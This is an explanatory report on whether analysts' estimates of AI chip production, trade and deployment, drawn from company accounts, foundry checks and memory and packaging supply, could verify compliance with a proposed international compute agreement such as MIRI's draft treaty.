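# Can commercial supply chain intelligence verify compliance with international compute agreements?

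## What a compute agreement would limit, and what outsiders can observe

Companies train and run AI models on specialized processors called AI chips, which they install by the thousand in data centers. Compute is the processing capacity of these chips. Large models need a lot of it, and the chips are expensive physical goods made by only a few firms, so some researchers have proposed that states limit AI by limiting compute, roughly as they once limited missiles and warships. A compute agreement would be a pact between states to limit, declare or locate AI chips, their production or their use, though no binding agreement of this kind exists.

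A government considering a compute agreement would want to know whether it could detect cheating by the others. Financial analysts, journalists and open-source investigators already estimate how many chips factories make, who buys them and where they run. They use company accounts, customs records, court files, satellite images and occasional leaks. This work is called commercial supply chain intelligence, and investors and chip buyers pay for much of it. Nobody designed it to verify compliance with a treaty, and whether it could is an open question.

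### From design to data center

A chip starts as a design, usually at a company that owns no factory. Nvidia designed the vast majority of AI chips in 2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. Google, Amazon and Huawei design their own. Outsiders can see product specifications and, if the designer is publicly traded, quarterly accounts. Dividing Nvidia's revenue by a guessed average price gives a first rough count of its chips. Huawei is not publicly traded and discloses much less.

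The design goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips. They also say that most AI chips were made on versions of its five-nanometer process, which probably only two or three plants support. TSMC publishes its revenue every month. Analysts supplement this figure with foundry checks, which are estimates of orders or output pieced together from suppliers, customers and industry contacts. The published categories combine AI chips with other processors, so analysts have to guess how much of each total comes from AI chips.

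High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. Two or three companies dominate this market. Estimators can use the supply of HBM to calculate the maximum number of finished chips. Nvidia's H100, the field's standard chip for comparisons, has five working stacks, so a million stacks cannot yield more than 200,000 H100s, however many processors the foundry makes. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory in one unit (TSMC calls its version CoWoS), and the capacity of the packaging lines also limits output. Finished packages go to server makers, several of which are listed in Taiwan and so must publish their sales monthly.

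The evidence up to this point is mostly about quantity. Once a server crosses a border, customs records can help show where it went, because they can list a product code, value, shipper and consignee. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest looking for a surge of imports into a region beyond what its declared facilities could need. They also note that making chips domestically or using older chips can avoid such a surge.

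Finally, the servers start running in a data center. A large one needs halls, cooling equipment and a heavy power supply, which satellites can photograph, and it gives off heat that infrared sensors may detect. Wasil and colleagues note that an owner can counter this by building underground, pumping the heat into a large body of water, or placing the data center inside a power plant, and can use shell companies to hide the purchase.

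Few companies operate at each step of the chip supply chain because the necessary equipment and accumulated skill are profitable only at enormous volume. A leading-edge plant costs tens of billions of dollars, and the most advanced plants depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Scher and colleagues conclude that outsiders could monitor this chain fairly easily and that a state would struggle to copy it in secret, but they make an exception for China's emerging domestic industry. That exception is very large for a compute agreement, because China would be one of the two most important parties, and TSMC's accounts, Taiwanese sales figures and import records reveal least about Chinese factories. And although only a handful of firms make the chips, the chips end up spread across a great many buyers.

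### Five things states could promise

The MIRI draft, published in November 2025, is a useful example because its rules include specific numbers. It describes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its Executive Council, and a technical body that would track chips. The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, defined as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, though the draft acknowledges that the political will for this does not exist. A government with a milder aim would set looser limits.

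The table lists five possible commitments, the facts someone would have to establish for each, and the nearest rule in the draft. FLOP (floating-point operations) measure the total arithmetic used to train a model.

| Commitment | What someone would have to observe | Nearest rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on chip production | Output of every plant able to make AI chips or HBM | Monitoring from fabrication onward; the Executive Council may limit annual output |
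| Cap on a country's total stock | Past production and imports, less exports and scrapped chips | A register of chip clusters, updated at least every 90 days |
| Ban on transfers | Shipments, including those through third countries, and the final owner | 14 days' notice and prior approval; presumption of denial for states outside the agreement |
| Duty to declare large sites | All sites above the limit, including those that nobody reported | Declaration within 120 days of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents |
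| Limit on use | The work that the chips are doing | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP; approval and monitoring above 10²² |

A production cap is closest to what analysts already estimate, at least for the part of the supply chain that runs through listed companies. A stock cap is harder to verify because this year's stock is last year's plus production and imports, minus exports and destroyed chips, and each of those figures has its own error. If a country holds a million chips and an outside estimate is accurate to within 1 percent, which is far better than anyone should expect, the estimate could still be off by up to 10,000 chips.

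To verify a transfer ban, an observer must identify the chips' last owner, who may not be the consignee on the customs form. Verifying a duty to declare sites requires something close to proof that no undeclared sites exist, though the declared ones are easy to check. Outsiders can find little evidence of whether limits on use are being followed. Power draw can show that a building is busy, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Scher and colleagues think that measuring power, heat and network traffic from the perimeter would give some clues, but that reasonable assurance would need some combination of inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and mechanisms on the chips themselves.

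### The 16-chip line

All such rules need a common unit, since chips differ in speed. An H100-equivalent (H100e) is the compute of one Nvidia H100, which estimators commonly compare with other chips at 8-bit arithmetic. The MIRI draft uses either 16-bit speed, which is 989 trillion operations per second for an H100, or a score that multiplies speed by the number of bits (989 × 16 = 15,824). These definitions give the same result for a chip that, like the H100, doubles its speed when the bits halve. But a chip with the H100's 16-bit speed and no faster 8-bit mode counts as one H100e under the draft and as half of one at 8 bits. Two honest auditors using different definitions could therefore disagree by a factor of two about the same warehouse, so a treaty would have to settle the definition before counting began.

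The draft's central limit is 16 H100e. Any larger set of chips must be kept in a declared and monitored facility if the chips share a location, work together over a network, or have links between machines faster than 25 gigabits per second in total. An office could therefore keep two standard eight-chip H100 servers unmonitored, but adding a third in the same building would bring all three under the rule. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely exceed the limit by accident.

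The number 16 follows from the training thresholds. At 8-bit precision and half its peak speed, one H100 performs about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day. Sixteen would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where monitoring would begin, and two years to reach the prohibited 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues think this is slow enough to deter most cheaters.

The commentary judges that a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and that one with 10,000 is probably still relatively easy. At 1,000 chips detection is uncertain, and below 100 it is expected to be very difficult. These are informed guesses, not measured detection rates, but larger sites are surely easier to find because they use far more power. Two H100 servers, which hold 16 chips, draw about 20 kilowatts at full load, while 100,000 chips at the same rate would draw well over 100 megawatts. The commentary accepts that a limit of 16 would be challenging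 to enforce, and relies on domestic authorities with powers to demand reports and sales records to find the small sites. It also suggests a staged version in which states declare sites above 100,000 H100e within ten days and those above 10,000 in the following thirty. There is precedent for adapting a rule to what observers can see, as the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty exempted underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect.

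### What would count as verification

Wasil and colleagues ask for warning signs that are "early and reliable", meaning that monitors would very probably notice a violation before the violator gained a meaningful advantage. Turning this into a working definition requires four quantities: the detection probability (the chance of noticing a violation of a given size within a given time), the rate of false alarms, the delay before the evidence arrives, and the smallest violation that matters.

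The last of these determines the others. Nuclear inspectors have an agreed figure, the "significant quantity", which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. Chips have no accepted equivalent, though the thresholds in the MIRI draft imply one. At the speed assumed above, 10²⁴ FLOP takes roughly 11,700 chip-days, so a cheat could use 16 chips for two years, 390 for a month, or 1,600 for a week. Verifiers would therefore need to detect a few hundred to a couple of thousand chips running for some weeks. The draft's commentary begins to express doubt about detection in this range, and a quarterly sales figure would arrive after the training run had finished. If the prohibited level were 10²⁶ FLOP, a cheat would need about 13,000 chips for three months, which would be much easier to notice.

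Even the looser limit would become harder to police over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, work that takes 13,000 chips now would take about 160 after four years. Their draft restricts research on AI algorithms partly for this reason. An agreement without such restrictions would have to keep lowering its threshold, and each cut would move it further below what satellites and trade data can detect.

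False alarms deserve more attention than they get. Suppose investigators screen 2,000 industrial buildings, four of which are undeclared data centers, with a method that catches 90 percent of real sites and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. They would find three or four of the data centers, but would also flag about 40 other buildings. That list would be useful to a journalist with time to make calls, but a treaty body that had to request an inspection of each building, against the wishes of a suspicious government, would struggle to continue after about ten inspections.

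### Analysts, governments and inspectors

Wasil and colleagues sort verification methods by whose cooperation they need. States can use "national technical means" without the consent of the country they suspect. In this classification, those means include satellite imagery, customs analysis, financial intelligence, energy monitoring and whistleblowers. Inspections need the suspected country to grant access, and tracking or reporting functions built into chips need the cooperation of manufacturers.

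Commercial analysts, like spies, work without the suspect's permission and study many of the same traces, but their tools are weaker. They cannot intercept communications or order a bank to report a suspicious payment. Nor can they use espionage, which is one way Wasil and colleagues envisage obtaining electricity grid data. A government can also compel chip owners within its borders to register. The analysts' advantage is that anyone can read their work. A government can publicly present a commercial satellite photograph or a trade record without exposing an agent, and the accused can respond to it.

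Under the MIRI draft, each party would consent to inspection and hand over a register of the location, type and quantity of the chips in its clusters, with serial numbers where available. Inspectors could then visit and check the register against the chips they find. Outside estimates would be needed only to test whether the declared totals are plausible and to suggest where else to look. The draft treats open sources as one of many inputs for locating chips.

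### Where the talks stand

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but have not agreed to any limits on chips. At a May summit in Beijing, they committed to a new round of AI safety talks (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). At a September summit in Washington, they announced a standing dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other of incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general.) The Associated Press article *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, but also quoted some experts' view that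 the working groups could keep problems from escalating.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Counting chips cannot verify the agreement because it concerns how armed forces use AI. Trump also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI kept under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen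 even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The next meeting is due in Miami in mid-December.

### Export controls as a stand-in

There is no compute agreement to study, so the closest test is the US rules on selling advanced chips to China, which work like a one-sided transfer ban. According to Bessent in the same AsiaOne report, the H200 was the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers could get under license in November 2026. The Commerce Department had just tightened the rules again, including those on overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. The controls have given smugglers a reason to hide chips and investigators a reason to look for them, so there is a record to examine, though the amount of undetected smuggling is disputed.

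Monitoring under an agreement should be easier in some respects than the export control record suggests. China never consented to the controls, so it does not have to declare anything and admits no inspectors, and analysts have no official figure to test their estimates against. An agreement would provide such a figure. It might also include a promise not to obstruct the other side's monitoring, as several Cold War arms treaties did.

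Other differences make a compute agreement harder to verify than export controls. Export controls cover only what crosses a border in one direction, so they reveal little about chips that China makes for itself and nothing about whether the United States is keeping within its own limit, which Beijing would certainly want to know. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will refuse any deal to pace AI development that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one. A mutual deal would need evidence about American data centers as well as Chinese ones. The likely violator is also different. Smugglers are mostly private traders who have to get chips past a customs service, but a government breaking an agreement would run the customs service and could decide what the local press and the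 power company were free to publish.

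## Estimating chip production from company accounts and foundry checks

Most companies that design and build AI chips are publicly traded and must report their revenue, but few have to report how many chips they made. Analysts therefore have to estimate production from revenue, and this conversion introduces most of the error.

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development. Its chip sales database contains estimates of how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and the Beijing company Cambricon have each delivered, and how much compute those chips provide in total. The group publishes its assumptions and much of its code, so anyone can see how it reached a number, which is rarely possible with the estimates that banks and consultancies sell. For most of its estimates, Epoch thinks there is a 90% chance that the true value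 is within a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. For an estimate of 100,000 chips, that range is roughly 67,000 to 150,000.

### From revenue to a chip count

Nvidia reports its data center revenue every quarter, split into computing products and networking equipment. Epoch AI starts with the computing revenue, subtracts 1 to 5 percent for software and cloud services, and divides the rest among chip models. Nvidia does not publish revenue by model, but its executives give investors many clues. For instance, they said that Blackwell, the successor to the H100's Hopper generation, brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025 and nearly 70 percent of data center computing revenue in the next quarter. Finally, Epoch AI divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price.

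Price is the least reliable input to the estimate. Nvidia has no public price list for these chips, large buyers negotiate discounts, and press reports often don't distinguish a chip's price from its share of a server's price. Epoch AI found reported H100 prices ranging from $20,000 to $40,000 and settled on $25,000 to $32,000 for 2024.

This simplified version of the calculation covers H100s and the closely related H200s, and uses the group's inputs for the fiscal year from February 2024 to January 2025.

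| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's computing revenue | $102.3 billion |
| Less about 3 percent for software and cloud services | $99.2 billion |
| Less $11 billion for Blackwell | $88.2 billion |
| Less 13 percent of computing revenue for the H20, a weaker chip for China | $74.9 billion |
| Divided by a price of $32,000 | 2.3 million chips |
| Divided by a price of $25,000 | 3.0 million chips |

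The revenue split between models is also uncertain. If the $74.9 billion could be 10 percent too high or too low, the extremes widen to 2.1 and 3.3 million chips. The true count would reach those extremes only if revenue were at the top of its range and price at the bottom, or the reverse. Epoch AI accounts for this with a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a price and a revenue split at random from their ranges, calculates the count, and repeats the process thousands of times. The interval covers the middle 90 percent of the results, which in this example would run from about 2.3 to 3.1 million.

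Adding up quarterly estimates justifies a narrower percentage error only if the errors are unrelated from quarter to quarter. An estimator who has misjudged Nvidia's usual discount will be wrong in the same direction every quarter, so adding more quarters will not reduce that error.

Prices can also shift without outsiders noticing. Cambricon, which is listed in Shanghai, is unusual in publishing unit counts. It sold 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 110,000 of them were the Siyuan 590, its main AI chip. It also estimates that the chip's average price rose by 26 percent in a year, probably because the largest customer in 2024 had negotiated a steep discount. An analyst without the unit counts who divided 2025 revenue by the 2024 price would have estimated sales of 139,000 Siyuan 590s.

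### Nvidia's own count

Estimates of chip production usually go unchecked because companies don't publish the true counts. In October 2025, however, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a conference in Washington that the company had shipped six million Blackwell and four million Hopper GPUs (graphics processing units) outside China. CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) misprinted the Hopper figure as four billion.

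The six million figure also needs correcting, because Huang was counting each die as a GPU. A Blackwell chip contains two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Epoch AI worked this out from the small print on his slide. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns, Reportedly Projects $500B in GPU Sales* (2025) reported the figure as six million Blackwell "units", and anyone who took those units for whole chips would have counted twice as many chips as there were.

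Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million Hopper chips, 7.5 percent too many, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, 15 percent too few. The errors almost cancel in the total (6.84 million against 7 million), so part of the error may come from how Epoch divided revenue between the two generations. The cancellation would help less under a compute agreement, because a Blackwell chip does the 8-bit work of roughly two and a half H100s. In H100-equivalents, the model's total is about 7 percent too low.

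Epoch AI suggests other possible causes. It priced Blackwell chips as parts of the GB200 and GB300, systems that combine them with another Nvidia processor. If Nvidia sold many of the cheaper standalone versions, the same revenue would mean more chips. Epoch AI's prices may also be too high. Rounding is an unlikely explanation, since 2.54 million chips would be about five million dies, and the head of a listed company has good reason to round down. For Hopper, the group's split implies $126 billion in sales, but Huang said $100 billion. Server parts and the L40, a less powerful chip that the model leaves out, could explain some of the difference but probably not all of it.

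I would be wrong to treat both results as equally good tests.

The Hopper estimate matches Nvidia's figure partly because Epoch AI adjusted its assumptions to fit that figure. In January 2026 the group found a bug that had made its code use higher Nvidia prices than intended. Fixing the bug pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's figure, so the group raised its price assumptions, which brought the total almost back to where it had started. This was a reasonable use of new evidence, but it makes the 15 percent error on Blackwell a better guide to the method's accuracy. Epoch AI is also less confident in its estimates for other companies than in those for Nvidia.

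Company figures can also include chips that have been ordered but not delivered. In March 2025, Manufacturing Dive reported Huang as saying that Nvidia had sold 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs to the four largest US cloud companies that year. He was presumably counting orders, because Nvidia's revenue was too low for it to have delivered that many. Even if he meant dies, which come two to a chip, 1.8 million chips at $33,000 each would come to $59 billion. Blackwell had brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January, and Nvidia's entire revenue for the next three months was $44 billion, according to Nvidia's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026).

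### Google and Amazon

Until 2026 Google kept its AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), for its own data centers, so it had no chip sales to report. It buys them from Broadcom, an American company that turns Google's designs into finished products, so Epoch AI uses Broadcom's accounts to estimate Google's spending on TPUs. Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI semiconductors in fiscal 2024, of which custom processors made up about $8 to $8.5 billion. Its two main customers for these were Google and Meta. Meta had to disclose that it spent about $987 million with Broadcom, because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board. Subtracting that leaves $7 to $7.5 billion for Google, an estimate that would be much less precise without Meta's disclosure.

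The group estimates the price of a TPU by adding up the cost of its silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, then dividing by one minus Broadcom's gross margin. Outsiders can only guess at that margin from executives' remarks. A TPU that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at a 50 percent margin and for about $14,300 at 65 percent.

In January 2026 Epoch AI revised its TPU figures after experts told it that Google switches from one generation to the next faster than it had assumed. Its estimate of the number of chips rose by only about 5 percent, but its estimate of their total compute rose by 36 percent, because the revised mix included more of the powerful recent models. An error in the assumed mix can therefore distort a compute estimate even when the chip count is nearly right. The mix also changes quickly. Somala and You (2026), in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*,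 estimated that TPU shipments grew by about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026 while their compute doubled, which implies that the average TPU went from about 2.1 to 2.5 H100-equivalents.

The largest documented error concerns Amazon's Trainium2 chip. In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that 2.5 million had been made. A month later Amazon told investors that the number was just over 1.4 million, so the estimate was 1.8 times Amazon's figure. Epoch AI had no useful revenue figure to start from, so it looked at two large data centers that it believed held about a million chips, then guessed what share of all Trainium2 chips these represented. It relied partly on figures from SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the chip industry. Epoch AI still publishes a version of this estimate, which gives 1.9 million with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Amazon's figure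 is near the bottom of that interval.

Morgan Stanley had come much closer a year earlier. In February 2025 the bank looked at how TSMC was allocating its packaging lines and forecast 1.1 million Trainium2 chips for that year. SemiAnalysis thought 2024 output was about a quarter of 2025 output, which would bring the two-year total to just under 1.4 million.

### Counting wafers, packages and memory

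Packaging figures like Morgan Stanley's can be used to check chip production estimates by starting from a chip's components. Epoch AI has a separate model for this, which covers Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Epoch estimates how much of each of three components the world produced and how much these four designers used.

TSMC makes logic dies on silicon discs called wafers and reports how much revenue it earns from each generation of its process. In the last quarter of 2025, its 3-nanometer wafers brought in $8.01 billion. At $20,000 per wafer, that is about 400,000 wafers. Epoch AI's price range of $17,000 to $22,000 gives between about 364,000 and 471,000. Epoch AI then scales up its estimate to include other foundries, which it thinks have about a tenth of the world's advanced capacity.

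SemiAnalysis put TSMC's output for that quarter at 385,000 wafers. Epoch AI's figures were 4 to 13 percent higher in every quarter of 2025, possibly because it assumed a constant price. This gap matters because the four designers' AI chips used only about 10 percent of advanced logic wafers in 2025, while phone and computer processors took much of the rest. The disagreement about total output is about as large as the number of wafers used for AI chips, so wafer revenue alone is a poor basis for estimating AI chip production.

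Packaging is far more informative, because the four designers used about 87 percent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in 2025. TSMC does not publish that capacity, so Epoch AI uses trade press figures of 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later, and assumes steady growth in between. This gives roughly 645,000 packaging wafers for 2025. An estimator converts wafers into chips by multiplying by the number of packages that fit on a wafer and by the yield, the fraction that work.

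The group estimates total revenue from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by dividing one supplier's HBM revenue by its market share. Micron, an American memory maker, earned nearly $2 billion from HBM in its fiscal fourth quarter of 2025. If Micron had 20 percent of the market, the total was about $10 billion, and if it had 25 percent, about $8 billion. The market shares come from Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, and may be wrong. The quarterly totals add up to roughly Micron's own figures for the whole market, which are $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025.

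Timing is another source of error. A chip's memory goes into the package about eight weeks before the chip ships, and its logic wafer leaves the foundry about ten weeks before, so Epoch AI assigns much of each quarter's demand to the previous quarter. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimated that the compute sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that pace, each quarter is about 26 percent larger than the last, so an estimator who counts chips correctly but puts them in the wrong quarter can be off by that much.

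Some chips never appear in revenue, or appear much later, but a production cap would have to cover them. When the United States stopped exports of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote down $1.9 billion of inventory. Epoch AI divided this by its estimate of what an H20 costs to make and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matches independent reports. Reuters reported that Nvidia also held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so a count based on sales alone would have missed about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

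### How much agreement between analysts is worth

The table compares Epoch AI's results with those of JP Morgan, a bank whose analysts follow the packaging lines, and SemiAnalysis.

| Quantity | Epoch AI | Other estimate | Epoch AI's difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging wafers for Nvidia, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 (JP Morgan) | −3% |
| Packaging wafers for AMD, 2024 | 49,000 | 45,000 (JP Morgan) | +9% |
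| Packaging wafers for AMD, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 (JP Morgan) | +6% |
| Packaging wafers for Google, 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000 (JP Morgan) | −27% |
| Packaging wafers for Google, 2025 | 81,000 | 96,000 (JP Morgan) | −16% |
| TSMC 3-nanometer wafers, 2025 | 1,278,000 | 1,185,000 (SemiAnalysis) | +8% |

The Google figures are not quite comparable, because JP Morgan counts all of Broadcom's packaging, which may include chips for Meta and others. The other figures agree well, and Epoch AI cites this agreement as a reason for confidence in its annual totals.

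But these estimates are less independent than they look. Epoch AI relies heavily on SemiAnalysis for chip prices. It takes its packaging capacity figures partly from the trade site SemiWiki, then checks its results against SemiWiki's figures for each customer's share. JP Morgan does not publish its method, so outsiders can't tell how much it shares with the others. All of them use the same earnings calls, and their contacts in Taiwan probably overlap.

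Suppose five analysts are each typically wrong by 15 percent. If their errors were unrelated, their average would typically be wrong by about 7 percent. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8 because the analysts relied on the same few facts, the average would still be wrong by about 14 percent, and their close agreement would make it look much more accurate than it was. Manufacturers' disclosures are a harder test than agreement among analysts. The estimates matched the disclosures for Hopper, though partly through fitting, missed by 15 percent for Blackwell and 80 percent for Trainium2, and did well on the H20 write-down.

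### The memory that nobody accounted for

Subtracting the four designers' use from world supply leaves a residual that no identified buyer accounts for. A verifier would look there for secret production. The most promising example is from the fourth quarter of 2024, when Epoch AI could not assign 36 percent of the HBM supplied, about $2.65 billion out of $7.5 billion. Chinese companies had reportedly been stockpiling HBM before US controls on exports to China took effect at the end of December. The residual fell to 15 percent, about $940 million, in the first quarter of 2025.

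The amounts fit this explanation fairly well. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung exported about seven million HBM stacks to Chinese companies in December 2024 alone. If each stack held 16 gigabytes and cost $12 to $15 per gigabyte, the stacks were worth $1.3 to $1.7 billion in total. Subtracting that from the fourth-quarter residual leaves 13 to 17 percent of the market unassigned, close to the unassigned share in the following quarter.

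However, the four designers used between 64 and 68 percent of HBM throughout 2024, so about a third was unassigned in every quarter. The dollar value of the unassigned HBM jumped at the end of the year because the market grew, but its share hardly changed. An analyst watching the percentage would therefore have seen no warning in December. Chinese companies could buy HBM legally all year, which may explain the unassigned share in the earlier quarters. The fall in early 2025 is the clearer signal, but it came after the memory had reached China.

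A residual can also have causes other than stockpiling. Some of the supply goes to designers outside the model, such as Meta and Microsoft, and some sits with suppliers and contractors whose stocks the group does not estimate. For packaging, the residual may be idle machines. The four designers used 98 percent of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024, 99 percent in the first quarter of 2025 and 83 percent in the second, when TSMC was adding lines quickly. Unused new equipment is a more ordinary explanation for the remaining 17 percent than hidden production.

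Subtracting known demand from supply also magnifies the errors in the estimates. If supply is 100 units, give or take 10, and known demand is 90, give or take 10, the residual is 10, give or take 14. In many of Epoch AI's simulations for early 2025, the four designers used more packaging than existed, which is impossible and shows how uncertain the quarterly figures are. Epoch AI trusts the annual residuals more. For 2025, it puts the chance that known demand exceeds supply at about 5 percent for HBM and near zero for packaging. It treats the residual as a rough indication of where supply went, and its documentation gives the late 2024 figure as 36 percent in one place and about 38 percent in another.

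Even a real residual is too coarse to answer most of a treaty body's questions. About 10 percent of the $35 billion HBM market in 2025 was unassigned. At $15 per gigabyte, that $3.5 billion would buy the memory for nearly three million H100s. A violator would need about 13,000 H100s to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, and their memory would cost about $16 million, or 0.04 percent of the year's market.

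### How analysts make foundry checks

TSMC's packaging capacity is the best single guide to AI chip output, and outsiders know it only through foundry checks. The firms that sell these checks keep their contacts and calculations private, so only the general method is known. An analyst asks companies about their own orders, such as those that supply the foundry's packaging machines, make the boards beneath the chips, test finished chips or build servers. If an equipment maker has delivered enough machines for another 10,000 wafers a month, and server makers expect a matching rise in chips, the analyst can put rough limits on the foundry's output.

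The law limits how specific these conversations can be. US insider trading rules forbid employees to sell confidential figures that would move a share price, and in 2011 an account manager at TSMC pleaded guilty to charges over passing the company's sales data to hedge funds. To stay within the law, careful analysts combine pieces of information that are harmless on their own. A published capacity figure may therefore rest on several layers of inference that readers cannot check.

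Analysts' estimates are hard to check because the actual figures are seldom published. In April 2026, for example, TrendForce (2026), a Taiwanese market research firm, lowered its forecast for the year's growth in shipments of high-end AI chips from 26.8 percent to around 26 percent. Nvidia does not regularly publish unit counts, so it may never be possible to check a forecast this precise. Trainium2 is one of the few chips for which the actual figures did emerge, and Morgan Stanley's packaging forecast for it did well. Price estimates have been less consistent. One research firm put Google's TPU v7 at $8,000 when other reports had it at $12,000 to $13,000, and an estimator who used the lower price would have counted at least 50 percent more chips.

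Investors pay for most of this work, and they care mainly about whether sales will be higher or lower than the market expects. An analyst whose estimates are 15 percent too high every quarter can still predict each rise and fall correctly and keep clients, but a verifier who added up those estimates would overstate the national stock by 15 percent. Analysts' contacts at suppliers also tend to overstate demand because it is in their interest. In a shortage, buyers may order the same parts from two companies and later cancel one order, so an analyst who adds up orders will count chips that are never made.

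An agreement would add a worse problem, because it would give a government that wanted to hide production a reason to feed false figures to the analysts' contacts. Bankers are not specifically trained to spot this. The best protection is probably to compare figures that should match from contacts who do not know one another, but that is difficult when one foundry does most of the packaging.

Estimators also make ordinary mistakes. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that its database of chip owners had counted some of Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, which inflated the world total by about one million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent. Epoch publicly corrected the figure, but a bank that keeps its estimates private would not have had to disclose such an error.

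### What keeps the accounts honest

All these methods depend on companies publishing truthful accounts, and US law gives them strong reasons to do so. Executives must certify each quarterly and annual report, and a willfully false certification can bring up to 20 years in prison. Investors who lose money on a misleading report can sue. A large company must also have an outside auditor examine its annual accounts and test its internal controls, the procedures meant to catch errors and fraud. Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2026) shows that its auditor did both. Quarterly accounts, which analysts use most, are unaudited, however.

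Nvidia's troubles in late 2026 are a useful test of these safeguards. On November 17 the company published its results for the October quarter without the full report it normally files the same day, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*. On December 4 it missed the legal deadline for that report and said it would use a five-day extension. It had found material weaknesses in its financial reporting controls, partly because senior managers had not disclosed relationships as company policy required. Nvidia warned that the weaknesses could lead to a material misstatement that nobody would catch in time, according to Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia acknowledges "material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting"*. It is also re-examining certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan and how it accounted for them.

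The company also said that investors should no longer rely on its earlier assessment of its controls or on the auditor's report about them, according to MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed* (2026). The revenue figures may still be right. Nvidia has announced no restatement, and one analyst told MarketWatch that the notice appeared to remove the bigger risk, a misstatement of the accounts. But Nvidia's revenue is the most important input to the best public estimate of the world's compute, and for now one of the main assurances that it is reported accurately is missing. The episode also shows the rules working, since they forced the company to disclose the problem within weeks of its board opening an investigation.

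Even perfect accounts would leave gaps, because auditors check money and have little reason to count chips. Nvidia reported $89.0 billion in data center revenue for the quarter to July 2026. One percent of that would buy about 24,000 Blackwell chips at 2025 prices, so an error too small to concern most investors could hide more compute than a prohibited training run would need. The accounts can also mislead about where chips go. Nvidia billed 18 percent of its fiscal 2025 revenue to customers in Singapore, but deliveries there made up less than 2 percent, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Delays 10-Q Filing After Disclosing Material Control Weaknesses* (2026).

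A company can also disclose less without breaking any law. AMD does not usually report its AI chips separately from its other data center processors. Intel gave a sales target for its Gaudi AI chips in 2024 and then, as far as Epoch AI could find, stopped reporting their revenue. If Nvidia's executives stopped commenting on the mix of chip models, estimators would still know the company's total revenue but would have to guess much more about which chips it came from. They could instead estimate production from packaging and memory, but they would then rely more on foundry checks.

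Outright falsification would be harder, because each company's sales appear as costs in its customers' accounts. To hide a tenth of its output, Nvidia would have to keep its accounts consistent with those of TSMC in Taiwan, the memory makers in South Korea and the United States, and its own customers. Someone at one of these companies would probably notice the fraud or reveal it. A fraud of 1 percent would go undetected, because estimates of output ordinarily differ by at least that much.

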